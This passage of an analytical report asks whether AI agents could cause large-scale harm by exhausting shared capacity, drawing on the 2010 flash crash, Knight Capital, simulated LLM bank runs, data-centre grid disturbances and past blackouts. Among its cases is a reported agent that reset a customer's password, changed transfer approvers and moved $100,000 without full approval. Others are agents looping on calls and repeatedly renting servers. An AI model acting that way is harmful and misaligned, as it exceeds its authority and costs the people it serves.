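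Prices can also move flexible work away from busy periods if someone has told the agent to limit costs. Flat subscriptions, such as GitHub's Copilot plans, weaken this effect. But if a million agents wait for a price to fall below the same threshold, they will all start when it does. A mild version of this problem occurred in the road game. When agents saw the previous day's travel times, about 70% chose the road that had been faster, which made it the slower one. A price that rises as soon as requests arrive would prevent part of such a rush, but one that changes only once an hour would not.

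## Does the flash crash show what agents could do to financial capacity?

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows that one program with an ordinary goal can help exhaust a market's liquidity within minutes. It is much weaker evidence that such programs could cause large-scale harm, because share prices recovered most of the sudden fall within the hour and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. No AI agent took part, but the program sold by a fixed rule that took no account of price, so it was reckless in much the same way as an agent that spends without checking its bill.

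### How the buyers ran out

The crash began in the market for E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the seller gains when the index falls. Buyers post the prices they are willing to pay, and a seller in a hurry takes the best offer, then the next best, and so on. These offers are the market's capacity to absorb sales. At the worst moment on 6 May, they had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning, although investors still had plenty of money.

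Staff at the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares, reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Share indices were already down when, at 2:32 pm, a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against further falls. Mother Jones (2010) identifies the firm as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. The firm's program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

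A rule like this normally restrains a large seller, since heavy trading usually means that there are many buyers. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the firm could instead have sold the contracts as one block, passed the order to a broker or managed the sale itself. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas within the previous year the firm had taken more than five hours to sell a similar number using a mix of people and programs that took account of price.

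High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding much for long, so they soon began selling too. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the combined selling pushed the futures down about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. In 14 seconds just after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings because they were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. The fund manager's program counted these trades as volume and sold faster.

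A simple model shows how strong such a loop can become. Suppose other traders produce a volume of B contracts per minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands m times before it reaches someone who keeps it. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, it will try to sell 0.09 × (B + mS) in the next. Its sales settle at

S = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09m).

The market traded 5.7 million E-minis that day, or roughly 14,000 per minute of normal trading hours. With B at 14,000, the program sells about 1,400 contracts per minute if each contract it sells changes hands once, 2,700 if each changes hands six times and 12,600 if each changes hands ten times. If each changes hands more than about 11 times, the program's sales grow every minute until the order is complete. The formula has the same mathematical form as the one for delays in a queue.

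The fall spread to shares because traders who profit from gaps between related prices bought the cheap futures and sold shares. The main indices, by then more than 4% below the previous day's close, fell a further 5–6% within minutes. Many automated traders then stopped trading because prices had moved further than their programs allowed. For some orders, the only offers left were placeholders that dealers had posted at absurd prices, not expecting to trade. Shares in Accenture, a large consultancy, briefly sold for a cent.

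A shortage of network capacity added to the confusion. ForexLive (2010) reports that record traffic delayed the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities by 5 to 20 seconds or more. The regulators did not consider such delays the main cause of the crash, but traders who can't trust the displayed price have good reason to withdraw from the market.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers made new offers, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Many individual shares took longer, but most were back near their earlier prices by 3 pm. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those before the crash. The indices closed down about 3%.

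### Was the order really the cause?

The fund manager's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. This suggests that the order was dangerous only when buyers were scarce. The order made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry found the regulators' explanation unconvincing.

Academics disagree about how much the order mattered. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, who studied the E-mini trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. On that account, they did not start the crash, but their habit of selling quickly made it worse. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara put more weight on what happened before the order. They found that trading had become increasingly one-sided, which makes it risky to keep offering to buy. Andersen and Bondarenko dispute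 this evidence because the same measure peaked after the crash.

US authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with trying to move prices by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin reconstructed the flow of orders and doubted that Sarao's had caused the crash.

If Easley and colleagues are right, the order was a trigger, in the sense Bronson and colleagues use in describing metastable failures, and a different large sale could have set off the crash instead. A market with little headroom would then be vulnerable to a program that would cause no trouble on a quiet day.

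### Knight Capital

Compared with the flash crash, a faulty program in 2012 did much more damage to its owner and much less to everyone else. On 1 August, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on only seven of Knight's eight trading servers. On the eighth, customers' orders activated old code that split each order into smaller ones and should have stopped when it had filled the total. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part that kept count, so the code didn't stop.

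The program made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too.

The prices of some stocks jumped, but the wider market kept working. One reason is that the program bought some stocks and sold others in roughly equal amounts, leaving positions of more than $3 billion on each side, so it did not push the whole market one way. Knight itself ran out of capital, and outside investors rescued it with $400 million. A rival merged with it the following year.

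Knight's failure resembles that of the accounting agent that made 15,000 calls in an hour more than the flash crash does. Knight's software and the agent both kept repeating a step because they could not detect that they should stop, and their owners bore most of the cost. Even a visible failure can be hard to stop, because Knight's staff could see within minutes that something was badly wrong but did not know which software to turn off.

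### What carries over to computing and networks

The feedback in the flash crash has a close parallel in computing. The fund manager's program treated trading volume as a sign of spare capacity, although its own sales had helped to create that volume. Software that rents more servers whenever traffic rises makes a similar mistake if much of the traffic consists of retries. But when a price falls far enough, someone usually decides that it is a bargain and buys, which helps to stop the fall. Computer services mostly lack this kind of correction, because a slowdown does not prompt others to add capacity and most cloud services charge the same price when they are full. The sell order was also bound to end because its size was fixed, whereas agents' retry loops often have no limit on the number of attempts.

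Two recent episodes in the British government bond market illustrate that speed matters as much in markets as in computing. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* compares sales by pension funds and insurers in autumn 2022 with sales by hedge funds in spring 2026, after war broke out in the Middle East. The 2022 sales were about half as large but took place within a week. They overwhelmed the market, and the Bank had to buy bonds. The 2026 sales took about a month, and the market kept working.

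Language-model agents are usually too slow for the rapid reselling seen in 2010. An agent that manages a portfolio could more easily repeat the fund manager's mistake by starting a fast conventional trading program with careless settings.

Markets also have a shared signal, the price, that computing lacks. Everyone who trades E-minis sees the same price almost at once, and one participant's sales change what all the others see. An overloaded server sends errors only to its own users. Those errors can prompt many agents to retry or switch provider at once, but they don't alert the users of every other service. Computing overloads should therefore spread less readily than market panics, except where many services depend on one provider.

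The flash crash is a limited guide to how automatic halts would work today, because the rules have changed. In 2010 a market-wide halt required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which the crash did not reach, so the pause that helped was CME's own. Under the present rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops US share trading for 15 minutes, except late in the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. Individual shares also have their own price bands and five-minute pauses. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

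Trading halts can also cause trouble. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts triggered by falls of 5% and 7%. The halts closed its share markets early on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended the system that week. Investors may have rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling. In the United States, nearly 1,300 pauses in the trading of individual securities on 24 August 2015 made it harder to work out what funds holding those securities were worth.

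CME's five-second pause gave buyers time to return, but in a computer service a pause can make an overload worse. In the earlier example, a five-second stop started the retry storm. Pausing a computer service helps only if the operator also discards old requests and makes clients wait, as AWS's engineers did in October 2025.

The largest difference is that financial losses are easier to undo than outages. An exchange can cancel a trade and return the shares to the seller, at least when the price was extreme. This relief is limited. Someone who sold at half the usual price on 6 May couldn't have the trade cancelled, because the cut-off was a 60% difference from the usual price, and exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks. Even when a trade stands, though, much of one trader's loss is another's gain. A cloud company can refund a bill, as AWS did for most of the DN42 scan, but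 it can't undo an outage in a customer's service.

### Agents in trading in 2026

Few financial firms let AI agents trade freely. The Bank of England's July report found that trading firms used more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding support and surveillance. In April, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability told a parliamentary committee that firms had not yet adopted agents in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risk could grow quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

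The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, took a similar view in November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. It also gives figures from a survey of financial firms that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another UK regulator, published in October. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled. In response to another question, 46% said they had deployed agents that act for themselves within set restrictions. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. These are percentages of firms, not of money, so they don't measure how much trading agents could influence, since a single large fund could matter more than dozens of small ones.

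Officials worry most about agents reacting alike. In June, Breeden warned in *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers, that agents could amplify volatility if they responded similarly to the same prompts or triggers. She suggested that markets might need kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's committee, raised the possibility of a brittle, highly correlated market in a 2024 speech, summarised in Financial Institutions News' *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*. In October 2025 he told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

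By November 2026 Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Of these risks, the threat to liquidity best fits the flash crash. A market's capacity to absorb sales depends on the traders who normally offer to buy, and in 2010 many of them withdrew at the same time. If agents took over that role and many shared a model, they might all judge the market too risky at the same moment.

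The surveys suggest that few agents could yet do what these warnings describe, so central banks are relying on simulations. In Project Logos, the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, use a simulated market to study how language-model agents behave as portfolio managers. Breeden said the work would examine which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

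### Simulated bank runs

A bank run exhausts a different kind of financial capacity. A bank keeps only part of its deposits as cash and puts the rest into loans and bonds that pay out later. If too many customers withdraw at once, the bank has to sell those assets early at a discount, and it may fail even if it could eventually have paid everyone. Customers who fear this have a reason to withdraw before others do.

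*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents often caused financial failures without being told to. In one setting, fifteen agents held deposits in a simulated bank for 12 rounds. They could not communicate, and they saw the bank's finances one round late. The bank could survive if enough of them left their money in, but it failed in 77% of runs. In a second setting, eight lenders chose whether to renew a borrower's loans as they came due, and the borrower defaulted in 83% of runs.

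The researchers then tested three ways for agents to commit their money. The bank or borrower could pay agents to promise to stay, it could ask them to promise without payment, or the depositors or lenders could form a coalition themselves. Each cell below combines 35 runs, five for each of seven models.

| Arrangement | Banks that survived | Borrowers that repaid |
|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 23% | 17% |
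| Paid promises | 54% | 51% |
| Unpaid promises | 71% | 63% |
| Coalitions | 74% | 57% |

Paying agents to stay worked less well than having them promise to stay without payment, partly because the payments became new debts for the bank or borrower. Early commitments mattered most. When agents committed more than 45% of the money within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. This is partly because committed money could not leave. But in the bank runs, agents outside a coalition were also less inclined to withdraw. Their stated chance of withdrawing stayed near 20%, while that of agents in runs with no commitments rose towards 53%.

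The failure rates probably exaggerate the danger from real agents. Fu and colleagues chose financial conditions under which uncoordinated groups were likely to fail, though most banks also failed under the more favourable conditions they tried. All the agents in a run used the same model, and the bank had no deposit insurance or support from a central bank. The agents also stated a probability of withdrawing, which the software used to draw an action at random. An agent that stated 5% in every round would have a 46% chance of withdrawing within 12 rounds, even if it would have chosen to stay each time.

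With no commitments, the DeepSeek agents kept their bank open in all five trials, while both GPT models and Claude Sonnet lost theirs every time. The experiment included no human groups, so it can't show whether agents are more prone to bank runs than people.

In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) used a language model to imitate human depositors. Each simulated depositor decided whether to withdraw and could post a message to others. The researchers based the network of contacts on Twitter activity during the US bank failures of March 2023. Runs were more likely and faster when a bank's depositors had more connections to each other, even when the bank's finances were unchanged. When news spread between banks, the risk of failure rose abruptly once the strength of the spillover reached about 0.10 on the model's scale. The researchers present this as a proof of concept,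 not a forecast, but it suggests that even weak links between depositors can sharply raise the risk of failure. AI agents that read the same news feeds would have such links even if they never exchanged messages.

### Payments and deposits

Deposits can already move quickly without agents. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day in March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Agents could shorten the warning further, because they could act without waiting for customers to notice the news, worry about it and find time to log in. According to Business Quarter, the Bank's committee sees a risk that widespread use of agents could speed up deposit movements, which might leave banks and regulators less time to respond.

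The sums that agents move could become large, although a run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank would need an unusual concentration of money. Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, cites a report that Meta's Muse agent reached 2.5 million US downloads between 8 and 19 September 2026. If each of those agents managed $5,000 of savings and moved it to another bank on the same afternoon, the transfers would total $12.5 billion. That is less than a third of the withdrawals requested from Silicon Valley Bank, and it would come from many banks.

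Deposit insurance is the standard protection against bank runs, because insured customers have little reason to rush to withdraw their money. It gives less protection against agents that move money for a better interest rate. Banks can make long-term loans partly because most savers never bother to switch, but an agent told to find the best rate would switch readily. If savers adopted such agents gradually, banks could adjust by holding more cash or paying savers more. The danger would be greater if many agents relied on the same rate comparison and moved money out of the same few banks on the same day.

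Agents can also drain a single customer's balance. Jones Walker describes a reported case in which an agent reset a customer's password, changed which accounts could approve transfers and moved $100,000 out of the customer's account without the customer's full approval. Jones Walker does not explain what task the agent was pursuing, so it is unclear whether the agent was reckless or under someone else's control.

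A more ordinary risk is that an agent that receives no confirmation of a payment may pay again, much as the DN42 agent rented its servers several times. Payment companies often give each payment a unique reference so that their systems ignore an exact repeat. This works when ordinary software resends the same request, but an agent that fills in the form again may create a new payment with a new reference. The Bank of England's July report also raises the question of who would supply the cash to cover failed, disputed or reversed payments while banks sort them out.

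Large numbers of agents could overload banks' computers without moving any money, for example by checking balances every few seconds. Halting payments for 15 minutes, as exchanges halt share trading, would be a poor remedy. A trading halt delays some investors, but a payment halt would leave people unable to buy food or fuel, which is the harm it should prevent. Banks can instead limit or refuse agents while still serving other customers, and some have already restricted automated access to customer accounts. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA has asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by agents at all. But a bank must recognise an agent to limit it, and an agent that logs in with its owner's password may look like the owner.

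## Could agents' demand for electricity cause a blackout?

AI agents are unlikely to black out a grid merely by using too much electricity, because the chips that run them can draw only a limited amount of power. A sudden fall in demand is more dangerous. On the morning of 22 July 2026, data centres in Virginia stopped drawing about 3,800 megawatts (MW) from the grid within two minutes, nearly five times the average demand of San Diego. A broken power line, not agents, caused the drop, and the grid withstood it. But a mass shutdown of agents could produce a similar drop.

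### How a grid stays in balance

The frequency of a grid's alternating current shows whether supply matches demand. It should stay at 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, and large generators spin in step with it. The generators lose some rotational energy and slow down when demand exceeds supply, and they speed up when supply exceeds demand.

If the spinning machines hold energy E and the grid has a surplus of power ΔP, the frequency f initially rises at a rate of

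f × ΔP / (2E).

On a 60 Hz grid whose spinning machines store 200,000 megawatt-seconds of energy, a sudden shortage of 1,000 MW would lower the frequency by 0.15 Hz in the first second if nothing else reacted, and a surplus of 3,200 MW would raise it by about half a hertz. Generators disconnect to avoid damage if the frequency strays too far, so the first reserves have to respond within seconds.

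European grid operators keep three kinds of reserve, which their association, ENTSO-E, describes in *The Network Code on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2013). The first stops the frequency from drifting further, the second returns it to 50 Hz, and the third replenishes the other two. According to ARERA, Italy's energy regulator, continental Europe traditionally sized the first reserve for a sudden shortage or surplus of 3,000 MW, the worst combination of failures operators expected. That is about the output of two of the largest nuclear reactors. ENTSO-E's *Explanatory Note for FCR Dimensioning* concluded that this amount had proven sufficient. Operators have since adopted a probabilistic method for sizing the reserve, as described in ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves*.

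Reserves replace missing power, but they don't stop a failure from spreading as current shifts from a failed line to others. Automatic switches called relays disconnect any line or generator that goes outside its limits, which protects that equipment but leaves the rest with more to carry. Operators therefore try to run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single component.

### The Iberian blackout

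Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. The official inquiry, summarised in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), found many interacting causes. The main problem was high voltage, and excess demand was not one of the causes. Voltage tends to rise on lines that carry little power. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work.

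Earlier that day, operators had calmed a series of power swings with measures that reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage was low. Staff had to reconnect these by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

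At 12:32:57, plants producing 355 MW near Granada disconnected. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further for the others. Many plants also had protective settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. By 12:33:21, the last alternating-current links to France and Morocco had disconnected. The blackout was complete eight seconds later, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

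The three losses add up to 2,010 MW, well within the 3,000 MW that Europe's reserves were meant to cover. More reserve power would not have fixed the voltage. Automatic systems also cut off customers, the usual last resort in a shortage, but that couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage and may have reduced the load on the lines even further.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports no significant disturbance in Europe outside Spain and Portugal, apart from a brief disruption in a small part of France. Restoring power took about 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. Judged by duration alone, the blackout falls short of large-scale harm, although even a blackout of less than a day can kill people.

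### Why agents' consumption has a ceiling

A reckless agent can't make a chip draw more than its maximum power, no matter how many unnecessary tasks it starts. Once every chip in a data centre is busy, further requests wait in a queue and the site's electricity use stops rising. The site's transformers and grid connection set another limit. Raising either limit takes construction that the utility knows about in advance.

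By November 2026, New Carlisle, which Amazon and Anthropic use, had become the largest AI data centre, with about 1,037 MW of computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Cooling and other equipment would bring its total to roughly 1,240 MW. Epoch AI says its estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so the total could be about 1,740 MW. Even an instant jump from zero to full power would be much smaller than 3,000 MW. A real jump would be smaller still, because idle chips also use electricity and an expensive data centre rarely goes unused.

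Correlated demand could have a larger effect if it raised consumption at many sites at once. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and expects up to 30,000 MW more by 2030, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). If all these sites simultaneously raised their consumption by a tenth of their capacity, demand would jump by about 1,000 MW today and up to about 4,000 MW in 2030. The ceiling is therefore much less reassuring for the industry as a whole than for a single building.

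Agents could also do harm gradually, by running chips that would otherwise be idle on a hot afternoon when electricity is scarce. Grid operators would have more time to respond. They can start more power stations, ask large customers to use less and, if necessary, cut off neighbourhoods in turn. The fictional cascade on Schneier's website includes such rolling blackouts. These blackouts would be serious for the people affected, but operators impose them to prevent an uncontrolled collapse, and cutting power to data centres first would remove much of the excess demand.

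### When data centres disconnect

The chips' maximum power draw limits how far a data centre's demand can rise, but most of that demand can disappear from the grid within a fraction of a second. Data centres have batteries and generators to protect their computers from disturbances on the grid. When a site switches to them, its computers keep running but stop drawing power from the grid.

On 10 July 2024, a device protecting a Virginia power line from lightning failed. Equipment on the line repeatedly tried to restore the connection, causing six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The grid's protective systems worked correctly, but data-centre demand still fell by about 1,500 MW.

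In its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, attributes the drop in demand largely to a rule used by some data centres. They switched to backup power after three voltage disturbances within about a minute and stayed on it until staff reconnected them by hand. The third disturbance came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then dropped off and did not return for hours. The rule made sense for each data centre, but it caused the sites that shared it to disconnect at the same time.

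Another large drop followed in Virginia on 17 February 2025. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

The drop in demand in July 2026 was more than twice as large as the one in 2024. A conductor pulled loose from a line belonging to Dominion, the local utility, probably because badly tightened bolts had let a joint overheat (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The loss of their demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect about a minute later (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*). Dominion's total load fell by 22%.

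The second wave resembles the start of the Iberian cascade, except that customers disconnected rather than power plants, and this time the cascade stopped. Some equipment that raises voltage disconnected automatically, operators switched on equipment that lowers it, and PJM told power stations to produce less. PJM brought its imbalance back within the permitted range in nine minutes, where the rules allow 30, and the data centres returned within half an hour. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, though it later called the scale and speed of such events a serious threat.

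The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz in 2024 and 60.092 Hz in 2026. The drop in demand in 2026 was about two and a half times as large and caused roughly twice the rise. Neither frequency was close to a dangerous level, because PJM belongs to a very large interconnected grid whose many generators together correct the frequency. Distant generators can do little to correct voltage, which is a more local problem, and in 2026 voltage made the drop in demand spread.

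Texas can get less help from its neighbours because its grid is largely separate from theirs. Its operator, ERCOT, has calculated that the grid can lose up to 3,200 MW of demand at once and keep its frequency stable. ERCOT also identified four groups of large computing sites where a single fault could disconnect more than that if every site ran at its full approved capacity, though none of the groups yet used that much. *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026) later mapped such groups again, including two in north and north-central Texas. In a 2025 presentation, ERCOT expected that the large sites it had approved or connected would reach about 20,000 MW by 2030, compared with a highest observed use of 3,352 MW at the time.

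McLaughlin reports for Reuters that ERCOT has identified at least 26 sudden drops in demand in Texas since 2023. In December 2022, a failed transformer led nearly 400 cryptocurrency mines, data centres and oil and gas sites to disconnect. This left a surplus of almost 1,700 MW, about 5% of the grid's demand, which forced 112 MW of generation to shut down. However, a review published by ESIG, a group of power engineers, found that all the Texas events it listed involved cryptocurrency mines and none involved a large conventional data centre. The Virginia events are therefore better evidence about the sites that run AI.

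Data centres can also disturb a grid without disconnecting. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports that their demand has oscillated widely within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to react. In AI training, thousands of chips can work and pause in step, which makes a site's demand swing. Agents are less likely to cause this unless a shared schedule or trigger synchronises them.

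### Can coordinated changes in demand black out a grid?

The limit set by chips would not apply if agents also controlled heaters, air conditioners or car chargers. Two simulation studies of internet-connected appliances disagree about how much damage sudden, coordinated changes in their demand could do.

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) found that sudden changes in electricity demand could cause a blackout. In a small test grid, a 30% jump in demand disconnected every generator. In a model of Poland's grid at its summer peak, a 1% rise started a cascade of failures that cut off 86% of demand.

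Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, using a model of a North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points and a more detailed representation of its protective systems. Coordinated changes in demand could still split the grid or trigger controlled power cuts to some customers, but those cuts usually restored the balance between supply and demand and prevented a total blackout.

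Which study is right depends largely on how well protective systems work. The Virginia event of 2026 favours the second study, because a real grid lost over a fifth of one utility's load and kept running. The Iberian blackout is a reason not to rely too much on that result. Spain and Portugal's automatic systems for cutting demand operated, but they were designed for a different kind of failure and did not prevent the blackout.

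Both studies also concerned deliberate attacks. An attacker can choose the hour when the grid is weakest, whereas reckless agents would have no reason to, though they might hit a bad moment by accident. If agents in millions of homes waited for the same cheap hour to charge cars, they could suddenly raise demand by more than any data centre could. Staggering the start times would prevent much of this jump.

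### New rules for data centres

Grid operators have had trouble predicting which data centres will disconnect. NERC (2026) says planning studies failed to predict the losses of demand that led it to issue a warning in September 2025. NERC then asked utilities and grid operators about their practices. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC found that, for 77% of the 33,282 MW of data-centre capacity it evaluated, grid models could not predict what would happen in a disturbance.

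NERC issued an alert at its highest level on 4 May 2026. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven actions, including collecting data centres' protective settings, testing new sites, installing recorders and setting up direct communication between grid operators and data centres. Grid companies had to report on their progress, but NERC could not penalise them for doing nothing.

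FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order from the US energy regulator on 16 July, gave NERC until 31 December to submit the first binding standards. The largest drop so far came six days after the order. The first standards will not set the size of disturbance that a data centre must tolerate, which NERC expects to settle in 2027.

That tolerance is called ride-through, which ERCOT (2026) defines as the ability of a large computing site to stay connected during brief, normal disturbances. Texas regulators have approved ride-through rules, but Utility Dive reports that a site that breaks them faces no immediate penalty.

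On 16 November, PJM asked FERC to approve ride-through requirements for computing sites of 50 MW or more, rather than wait for the national standard. New sites would have to comply before they connect, and existing ones would generally have a year from January 2027. PJM says the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event. NERC also submitted a proposal to FERC that month (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

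The Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, told SAN that NERC's guidance should reflect the technical limits of data-centre equipment and should not single out one industry. A site that stays connected through every disturbance does expose its computers to more risk. But solar and wind farms posed a similar problem when their equipment disconnected too readily, and PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019. The remedy is mostly better settings and equipment, so regulators can probably reduce this danger faster than the industry can quadruple its demand.

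### Stopping many agents at once

Ride-through rules would not prevent a drop in demand caused by the computing work itself stopping. If a company discovered a dangerous fault in a widely used model and halted every agent that ran on it, the chips would become idle within seconds. None of the drops described above began this way, but the change in demand on the grid would be much the same.

Suppose PJM's 10,000 MW of large computing sites are running at full power, agents account for 40% of the work, and an idle site still uses 40% of its maximum. Halting all the agents would remove

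10,000 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2,400 MW.

That is less than the drop PJM survived in July 2026. With 40,000 MW of sites, the same halt would remove 9,600 MW, far more than any drop PJM has experienced. Several companies would have to stop their agents at once to cause the full drop, because no single provider runs them all.

Restarting the agents could cause the opposite problem. NERC warned after the 2024 event that data centres should reconnect at a controlled rate, because a rapid return of demand is also hard to balance. A backlog of unfinished tasks could push every chip to full power as soon as the agents resumed.

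A gradual halt would avoid both jumps. If the drop of 2,400 MW were spread over ten minutes, demand would fall by 240 MW per minute, which would give power stations time to adjust. But the average agent would run for five more minutes, which would add roughly $4,000 to the bill for an agent like the one that ran up $50,000 in under an hour. A provider could prevent most of the other harm agents might do in that time by cutting off their access to tools immediately and reducing the chips' work more slowly.

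## What would turn an outage into large-scale harm?

An outage does large-scale harm when it stops a service that many people need to stay alive or earn a living, and lasts longer than whatever they can use instead. No AI agent has caused an outage like that, so the best evidence on how people get hurt comes from failures with other causes. A blackout in 2003 shows that a day without electricity can kill people, and a faulty software update in 2024 shows that one supplier's mistake can disrupt hospitals, banks and airlines at once.

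### Deaths in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power line in Ohio touched a tree, and the failure spread until more than 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario had lost power, according to *A Look Back at the Northeast Blackout of 2003 and Lessons Learned* (2023) by New York's grid operator, NYISO. New York City lost power shortly after 4 pm on a day when temperatures had passed 90°F (32°C). Power returned to some neighbourhoods by early the next morning and to the whole city by that evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

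Death certificates rarely mention a blackout, so counting only the deaths it obviously caused would miss much of the harm. In *Lights out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) instead estimated how many deaths the city would have had without the blackout. They fitted a statistical model to the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005. The model adjusted for weather, day of the week, season and long-term trends, and a separate term for the blackout days measured how far deaths exceeded what those factors predicted.

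Accidental deaths rose by 122% and all other deaths by 25%, or about 90 more deaths than expected in total. These percentages are rough because there were so few blackout days to measure. Anderson and Bell give 95% confidence intervals of 28% to 287% for accidental deaths and 12% to 41% for other deaths. Deaths stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, whereas they would have dipped if the blackout had only hastened the deaths of people who were about to die anyway.

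Most of these people probably died because of small losses that added up. *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout* (Prezant, Clair and colleagues) found that emergency calls for breathing and heart problems rose as respiratory devices failed. Pumps stopped sending drinking water to buildings of more than six floors, and stopped lifts stranded residents in their flats. The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* also lists slower ambulances and closed pharmacies as suspected causes. Heat probably made all of this worse, since the air conditioning had failed too. The Iberian blackout of 2025 came in mild weather. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, a rise of only 2.4%, and found no clear excess over the full week.

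The 2003 blackout reached the society level because power, transport and water failed together over a wide area. Whether it was large-scale harm depends on how many deaths count as "many". If the death rate among all 50 million people affected had matched New York's, about 560 people would have died, though cooler places with fewer tall buildings probably fared better. Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage* reports that some areas waited up to four days for power. That puts the blackout close to the threshold, and arguably over it.

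### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers an update containing 21 data fields for a program that expected 20. The program tried to read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), but that did not fix the machines that had already installed it, and at first staff had to repair each one by hand. The number of Windows machines online with the software was back above 97% of its usual level on 24 July and at about 99% on 29 July.

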